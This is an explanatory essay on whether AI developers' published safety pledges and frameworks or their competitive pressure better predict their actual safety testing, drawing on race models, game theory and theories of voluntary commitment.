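# What predicts safety practice at AI developers: stated safety commitments or competitive pressure

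## The question and what would count as an answer

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Others include Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu in China. All of them have signed at least one public safety pledge, but they also compete with one another. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. To predict how carefully a company will handle its next model, an outsider can therefore look at what the company has promised or at how much competitive pressure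 it faces.

Executives have provided evidence for both views, sometimes on the same day. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that only a law could make every company comply, which is roughly what one would expect him to say if competition weakens promises. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed the most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses while asking for stricter rules. Neither company is neutral. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissing Amodei's plan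 as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. For a study, what companies do matters more than what their executives believe about the force of promises.

### What developers have promised

The joint pledges began at the White House on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a bridge to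 government action. Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set a penalty for breaking the commitments or a procedure for checking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main flaw in the commitments' design.

At the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

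The next summit, in Seoul, produced a more demanding pledge. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, each agreed to publish a safety framework, a standing document that sets danger thresholds for severe risks and specifies what happens when a model reaches one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A pause pledge is a promise of this kind, to stop developing or releasing a model unless set safeguards are in place. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Two months earlier, seventeen Chinese companies had made their own pledge through China's AI Industry Alliance. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,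 2026) describes the latest American pledge, a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

The companies with frameworks had all signed the Seoul pledge, but the promise to stop varies a good deal from one framework to another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Their core is the if-then commitment. If tests find, for example, that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security and restrict how people can use the model. Eight of the twelve contained conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment, while Cohere's had neither.

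Some safety promises are now legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes safety duties. When a regulator can fine a company for breaking a promise, keeping it no longer shows that the promise alone determined the company's behavior.

### Practice, commitment and pressure

Safety practice is what a developer does to reduce the risks of its models, such as testing before a release whether a model can help with biological weapons. A stated commitment is a published promise about future safety practice, such as a promise to run those tests.

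The distinction is easy to lose in a study because companies produce so many documents. Publishing a safety framework fulfils the Seoul pledge, but the framework is itself another promise. Companies that signed did not reliably take even this step. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in early 2025 that seven signatories, including Mistral AI, Zhipu and Nvidia, had published no framework. By the December count, twelve of the twenty signatories had one.

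Vague wording limits how well a commitment can predict a company's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the commitments so vague that readers could hardly use them to predict a company's decisions or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is compatible with almost any conduct. If commitments turn out to be poor predictors of safety practice, the cause may be loose drafting rather than bad faith, and the two call for different remedies.

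Competitive pressure is the loss of sales, funding or technical lead that a developer expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. A company that holds a finished model back for a month of further testing, knowing that a rival will launch an equally good one next week, is under heavy pressure. If no rival were within a year of it, the pressure would be slight. Pressure in this sense could weaken safety practice or strengthen it, so a study should determine the direction from its data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One comment was that market forces would lead firms to release models even when they understood internally that great harm was probable. Another was that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", an accident like the American reactor failure of 1979 that turns the public and regulators against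 a whole industry.

### Three questions in one

"Which predicts safety practice better?" can mean at least three things, and people with different jobs need different ones answered.

A hospital choosing a supplier wants to know which developers are more careful than others, which is a question about between-developer variation, the lasting differences between companies. An evaluator who has worked with one company for years wants to know when that company is about to become more or less careful, which is a question about within-developer variation. A legislator deciding whether to make promises binding, or whether to let rivals coordinate on safety, needs to know what developers would do differently if someone changed only the promise or only the competition, which is a question about cause.

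The answers can diverge, even in a very small example. Take two invented developers, Aster and Birch, over two years.

| Developer and year | Tests promised | Close rivals | Weeks of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, year 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Aster, year 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Birch, year 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Birch, year 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

On average over the two years, Aster promised far more than Birch and tested for ten weeks against Birch's four, while each had two close rivals. The hospital should therefore read the promises and ignore the competition. In year 2, both companies added one test to their promises, but Aster's testing fell by four weeks and Birch's rose by four. Those changes exactly track the number of close rivals, so the evaluator should look at the competition and ignore the promises.

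The legislator can't tell from either pattern what to do. Suppose that Aster's founders fear a catastrophe and Birch's do not. That fear would explain both Aster's long list of promises and its long testing, and forcing Birch to copy the list might not make Birch test any longer. Or suppose that Aster's best engineers left for Birch between the two years. Their departure would let rivals catch up with Aster and leave it short of people to run tests, while the reverse would happen at Birch, and reducing Aster's competition would not bring the engineers back.

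To answer the two questions about prediction, an analyst sets aside some releases, forecasts the testing for each from promises alone and then from pressure alone, and checks which forecast has the smaller error. The better predictor of differences between developers may not be the better predictor of differences between one developer's releases. The best forecast may well use both promises and pressure, for instance if developers keep their promises only until a rival comes within a month or so. Answering the causal question also requires some basis for judging what a developer would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories disclose whether they acted differently than they would have without the pledge. Without such disclosure, an outsider has to infer this.

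### Why promises and pressure come tangled together

Promises and competition are hard to compare as predictors because competition partly determines what companies promise. In its Charter, which states its mission, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI before OpenAI does. This promise arose from a worry, quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that late-stage development might become a race without time for precautions. Competition can also weaken promises. A competitor clause lets a developer relax a commitment because of what its rivals do, and a developer can also do so by revising its framework. If a company cuts its promised testing from ten weeks to four when a rival catches up, and then tests for four weeks, its current practice will match its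 current promise perfectly. Anyone who compares only those two will attribute the four weeks of testing to the promise, even though the company shortened it in response to the rival.

A company's market position can determine whether a commitment applies to it. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4. A company that was still catching up could release new models without having to run the promised tests, so it may seem to have kept its commitments only because they never applied. The September version instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best model.

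Leading companies also have more money and staff for safety work, and governments ask them first to sign commitments. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored higher on conduct than other companies. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing reflected those practices more than it changed them, but it would still help predict conduct.

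Companies may also keep a promise for commercial reasons. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models can do, as they had promised, but Wang and colleagues observe that the market plainly rewards such reporting because it doubles as advertising. We can learn little about commitments from compliance of this kind. The informative cases are those in which keeping a promise means losing something to rivals.

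### Following the same developers over time

Data from a single point in time cannot separate the effect of commitments from that of competitive pressure. In year 1 of the example, Aster promises more than Birch, has fewer close rivals and tests for longer, so either factor could explain the difference in testing. Panel data, which are repeated observations of the same developers over time, add the second year and make it possible to compare each company with its own past.

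Analysts usually make that comparison with fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each developer or each period, and it removes whatever stays the same within it. For developers, this means replacing each figure with its distance from that company's own average. Aster's twelve and eight weeks become +2 and −2, and Birch's two and six become −2 and +2. This removes the large gap between the companies' averages, along with the influence of the founders' beliefs and anything else that held steady across both years. A constant for each period removes the influence of events that affect every developer alike, such as a new testing tool that all of them adopt at once.

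Neither constant would account for the engineers' move from Aster to Birch, because it changed the two companies at a particular moment and in opposite directions. Fixed effects control for stable differences between developers and for shocks they all share, but not for a cause that affects both competitive position and testing at one developer in one year.

The constants also remove information, more of it about promises than about pressure. Aster and Birch each added one test to their promises in the same year, so no variation in promises remains once the analyst removes the company averages and the yearly change common to both. The study then provides no evidence about whether promises matter, which a careless reader could mistake for a finding that they don't. The Seoul pledge is a real example of the same problem. Sixteen companies made it on the same day, so in a study of only those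 sixteen, the constants would absorb any effect it had. An analyst could detect an effect only by comparing them with developers that never signed or signed later, like the four that joined in February 2025, and those companies may differ from the original sixteen in many ways besides whether or when they signed.

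## What models of competition predict about safety effort

Economic models make opposite predictions about how competition affects safety. Competition leads developers to cut precautions in models of a race, where the first to finish takes most of the reward, but it can make suppliers more careful in models of a market, where customers can leave a supplier whose product fails. AI developers are in both a race and a market, so researchers should know which assumptions produce each prediction before they interpret a study's results.

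### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later papers extend or criticise. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

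A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Call the gap between them Δ, and suppose that the leader chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* is larger than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

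*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

A lead of 0.1 means the runner-up could catch up by giving up a tenth of full precautions. Nobody knows how many points on a real capability index that lead represents, so the model predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

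In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous. If capability and enmity both have a maximum of 1 and enmity is at that maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The risk rises because capability is drawn at random for each team, and the top two of five draws tend to be closer together than two draws alone, which makes the lead smaller. For a given lead, adding a team doesn't change the risk. If this model were right, a study that measured the lead well would therefore find no further effect of the number of rivals.

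Armstrong and colleagues' least expected result is that information about capabilities can increase risk. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, their formulas give a risk of zero when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A small cut in precautions helps a team little on average when it doesn't know how close the race is, but helps a great deal when both teams know they are level. At low enmity and low capability, however, public information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom wins a race with many teams.

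*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces part of this result to the assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In its model, a lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Public information about capabilities is then more dangerous than private information only if small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise openness often reduces the danger, because teams that find themselves far apart compete less. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release models, so the public case is closest to today's industry. It is much less clear how far a lead of a few points determines who gets the customers.

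### More firms, and more money for each

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budgets. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of the pool into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

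In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size. If it is larger, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster. It also gives such executives a self-interested reason to want rules that bind everyone.

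Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because developers can work on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris. In a crowded market, extra resources increase the risk. A study that estimates a single effect of resources over a whole decade could therefore average two opposite effects and find no effect. Nobody has established whether the real industry is above or below the critical size.

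### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) expresses the effect of competition in months. It models a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Safety research stays at 5 percent of computing power, so the model is about the labs' willingness to slow down rather than their testing.

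In one model, racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When a common rule sets the research share to maximize the labs' joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

To explain the difference, Gan asks what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The common rule accepts it if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the period, by at least the discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires a reduction of

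*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, the requirement is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the common rule requires. The 0.75 is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and the 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

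The contest and each lab's failure to count the full hazard of its own research multiply each other, so the share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead first counts the full hazard of its research, the chance falls to 33 percent, which leaves the contest to explain 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. For a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that the contest's share is 69 percent in the first order and 20 percent in the second, with an average of 44 percent.

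All these numbers describe assumed scenarios and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's share of the 8.3 percent. The prize will look important if one assumes that labs race hard and that little else could make them do so. The calculation is better evidence that the two causes reinforce each other than of the size of either.

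In the main version of the model, labs race harder as more join. Two labs would each spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, three would spend 50 percent, and four would spend the maximum of 95 percent. That version divides a fixed total hazard among the labs. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated.

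Restraint by one lab alone achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The two rivals still create most of the hazard, and each still gains from arriving before the other.

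Requiring more safety work helps less than expected, because labs respond by speeding up their research. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase their research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not pace, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race. A study that measured only weeks of testing would miss this speedup.

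### When a promise to slow down can hold

People who defend racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model to argue that the type of game depends on the chance of catastrophe.

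Suppose that two equally matched sides value winning at +1, losing at −1, a catastrophe at −9 and neither side building at 0. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a side that builds alone can expect 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.5. That beats the 0 from both holding back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building alone yields 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But if the other side builds, holding back yields −2.6 and racing yields −1.8, so racing is better. This game, called a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

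With these values the switch comes at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If winning were as good as catastrophe is bad, the switch would come at 50 percent. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who hopes to direct the whole future through AI might value winning at least that highly. The argument therefore applies to developers whose leaders fear catastrophe much more than they want to win, and outsiders can only guess which leaders feel this way.

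Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar conclusion in a game that unfolds over time. Two firms advance their technology until they stop for good, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. While the risk is low relative to profits, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both took roughly this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

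If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop after a limited advance, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and follow. If detection is slow, both may keep racing until disaster, even though both would rather stop. When trust is low, so that each firm thinks the other would probably never stop, they race in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

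Under this model, a developer that would stop only if its rivals stopped could sincerely write that condition into its framework, so a competitor clause need not be a sign of bad faith. The model also implies that developers will tend to pause together or not at all. In a panel study, the period constants would absorb a joint pause.

The models differ on whether one developer's promise would lead others to follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can benefit from commitment devices, and in the school's account, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a slight slowdown by one lab depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab has at stake regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is less. In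 Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that stake, so rivals would not respond.

Both results assume that the developer keeps its commitment. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to adopt the common rule's pace would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise that may be easier to keep, an agreement to share extraordinary profits from AI. Sharing narrows the difference between winning and losing, much as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the windfall clause model, firms often want to join even when they know how capable their rivals are, and those that join early do not want to back out once they learn more. Existing safety frameworks do not include profit sharing, and rivals know that a developer can revise its framework after publishing it.

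### How competition could make developers more careful

The models so far assume that safety does not attract customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, it loses the agency money and damages its reputation. Each agency can pay for extra training data to make such errors rarer.

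In a hypothetical example using Tsoy's formulas, two agencies sell fairly similar services in a market of 1,000 consumers. Each has costs of 0.40 per sale, including the expected cost of errors, and earns a profit of 57.6. If one agency makes its chatbot safer and lowers its costs to 0.30, its profit rises to 86.0, before subtracting the cost of the improvement, and its rival's profit falls to 51.4. The agency gains 28.4, but the two together gain only 22.2 because some of its gain comes from the rival. It would therefore be willing to pay more for the improvement than the amount by which the improvement raises their combined profit. Tsoy finds that competition generally has this effect on the firms that use a model.

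The result doesn't fully apply to the developers that supply the models. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little, because the firms that benefit from a safer model don't pay it for the full benefit. The analysis also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, since a safer product is often a better one, but that developers neglect rare catastrophes. If so, the same competitive pressure could lead a company to test more for bad advice and less for help with weapons, and a single safety score that combined the two would hide both changes.

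Liability gives a developer a reason to care about harm that its customers never notice. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first and release it later. Each firm pays for only part of the harm it causes, and an early release wins market share. The larger that advantage, the more likely the firms are to release too soon. The right level of liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still has its own reason to release first. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concerns a harsher case, in which developers keep racing even though they could all be ruined. Waiting then becomes worthwhile only if each developer's own liability exceeds a threshold.

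Reputation works like liability as long as the public can tell developers apart. But an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of the loss and would have too little reason to prevent it.

Competition can also cause delay. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe, especially if the two systems share weaknesses. When testing before release reveals little, both firms may wait, hoping the other will release first. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the typical outcome changes from premature release to too little early release, and then to no early release. A late release is therefore weak evidence of careful testing, since the developer may have been waiting for a rival to release first.

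In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful, and Emery and colleagues find that followers cut more corners than leaders. But a leader doesn't have to use its lead to improve safety. Emery and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others (2021) in which a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A study should therefore allow the effect of a lead to differ between leaders and followers.

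The table gives the predicted signs for one developer's effort against catastrophic risks, where a plus means more effort. Slowing down counts as effort.

| Change | Predicted sign | What could alter the sign |
|---|---|---|
| More close rivals | − (Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan) | 0 once the lead is known (Armstrong and colleagues); + for a single lab in a crowded field if each lab brings its own hazard (Gan); + if the developer waits to learn from rivals (Choi and colleagues). For everyday errors, competition may raise effort (Tsoy). |
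| Larger capability lead | + for the leader (Armstrong and colleagues) | − if rivalry is bitter (Stafford and others) |
| More resources for each developer | + with few developers, − with many (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | The number of developers at which the sign changes is unknown for the real industry. |

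## What theories of voluntary commitment predict

Several of the race models imply that a developer could gain by committing itself to more safety, but they do not explain why a firm would publish a promise that nobody enforces. Research on treaties, company policies and environmental pledges suggests five explanations. A developer may promise what it already does, or promise in public to make backing out harder. It may want a policy for show, hope to convince lawmakers that they need not regulate, or intend to be careful only as long as its rivals are. These explanations imply different relationships between promises and safety practice.

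### Promising what one already does

Under the selection account, careful firms sign promises that describe what they already do, so a promise identifies careful firms without making them careful. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made this argument about treaties. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties ask for only a modest departure from what the signatories would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, hears no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a developer that has kept all its promises may have made only easy ones.

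Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, and non-signatories did so in 76 percent. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups and still found that signatories were up to 27 percent less likely to restrict payments.

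The timing suggests that something other than signing led countries to lift their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before they signed. Von Stein controlled for measurable differences and found that countries in those last four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. After adjusting for unmeasured influences, such as how much a government valued sound economic policy, she concluded that the treaty itself had little effect.

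AI pledges may not work the same way, because the IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions, which is an unusually strict form of selection. Improvement before signing may also be an effect of the pledge, since a developer that expects to be held to a promise from June has a reason to hire testers in March. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that a treaty can both select its signatories and constrain them.

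If the only link between promises and practice were that careful developers are more likely to make promises, developers that promise more would be more careful, but adopting or weakening a promise would not change their practice. An increase in competitive pressure would reduce their testing by as much as if they had promised nothing.

### Making it expensive to back out

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilizing troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would embarrass it at home if it backed down. The binding account applies the second idea to developers. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now typically treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. A developer that builds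 a highly secure data centre before it needs one may reveal that it is careful, as in the selection account, but this does not make a later change of course more expensive, because the money is already spent.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in a brief on AI that backing down from a commitment can cause political, reputational or financial harm. Staff may leave and customers may switch to competitors. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract staff and customers, but they did not test this. Investors could want a company to keep its commitment, because breaking it may damage the company, or to abandon it, because keeping it may delay revenue.

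Courts and regulators can attach legal consequences to weakening a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within thirty days, and that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to give each update to the AI Office. Developers can still weaken their commitments under these rules, but it is harder to do so quietly.

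A binding promise can still be broken if competitive pressure rises enough. Suppose Aster, one of the two invented developers from earlier, would test a model for five weeks without any promise but has promised eight. Each extra week costs it $10 million in lost sales, and breaking the promise would cost it $50 million because staff and customers would leave. Keeping the promise costs $30 million, so Aster keeps it. If a rival's launch then raises the cost of each extra week to $20 million, keeping the promise costs $60 million, and Aster breaks it.

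If voluntary commitments bind developers, safety practice should improve after a developer adopts a promise, hold steady as competitive pressure rises over some range, and then drop suddenly. Practice should also decline after a promise is weakened, because a developer that shortens the testing period it promised can cut testing without breaking its word. A statistical model that assumes a steady decline as pressure rises would miss the sudden drop.

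### Keeping a policy for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. For example, a company might put up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the ban. When following a policy closely would interfere with the work, the organization keeps the formal policy but lets its staff do what the situation requires. They called this decoupling.

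Some theories of voluntary commitment predict more decoupling, or gaps between stated policy and actual practice, where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A car, for instance, is easier to inspect than a high school graduate's education. Customers soon find out whether an AI model writes good code, but they can't tell whether the developer properly tested the model's ability to help with a biological weapon. By this reasoning, decoupling should be more common in work on catastrophic risks than in work on everyday errors.

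Meyer and Rowan observed that organizations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ greatly in practice. If developers' frameworks are decoupled from practice, their promises should be of little use in predicting which developers are careful. Adopting or weakening a promise should not change practice, and pressure should have the same effect with or without the promise. Practice could still be good, because in Meyer and Rowan's account committed staff often make things work informally. A developer's engineers may therefore test thoroughly regardless of its framework.

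Decoupling should also lead a developer to give outside testers little access, since Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organizations to minimize inspection. Zhu adds that a decoupled developer should be less open about changes that weaken its framework than about changes that strengthen it. Poor internal communication could also leave changes unannounced. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* to "structural secrecy", meaning that specialization kept any one part of the organization from seeing the whole problem. Zhu points out that structural secrecy would not make changes that weaken the framework more likely to go unannounced than other changes.

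### Heading off regulation

Firms may also restrain themselves to prevent a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), political action is costly for consumers, so firms can deter it by voluntarily doing enough that a law would add little. Suppose a strict AI law would be worth 100 to the public compared with having no safeguards, and campaigning for it would cost 30. Developers can prevent the campaign by voluntarily providing safeguards worth just over 70. If campaigning costs only 10, they have to provide just over 90. Maxwell and colleagues found supporting evidence in data on toxic chemical releases.

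In this account, the threat of a law drives both promises and practice. Developers should promise and do more when a law looks likely, and less when the threat recedes. Developers under the same government face much the same threat, so differences in their promises should predict little about differences in their practice. When competitive pressure rises, a developer should keep up its safety work as long as it fears the law more than lost sales. It also has a reason to leave the work to others, because every developer benefits if no law passes.

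Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that agreements arranged by a government may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks stronger policy. The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 could fit either description. If Lyon's description is right, companies sign when the threat of a law is small, and practice should barely change.

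Innes and Sam (2008), writing about voluntary cuts in pollution, list several other motives, including avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections. A firm may also act early to encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. This is the opposite of pre-emption, because the firm wants the law to pass. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic is similar. If developers improve shortly before a law passes, the timing alone doesn't show whether they were trying to prevent the law or promote it.

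### Being careful only if rivals are

Some promises hold only while the other parties keep theirs. Downs and colleagues analyze two countries that agree to reduce tariffs from 100 percent. Both gain if both comply, but each could gain more for a time by cheating. They can deter this by threatening to suspend the agreement after any violation. In the paper's example, threatening a two-period suspension can support a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper.

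A competitor clause similarly makes a developer's safety commitments depend on what its rivals do, and the tariff example suggests that such promises become more fragile as they demand more. This theory predicts that safety practice will improve after a developer adopts a framework only if enough rivals make and keep similar promises. It also predicts that if one developer weakens its promise and cuts its testing, the others will do the same.

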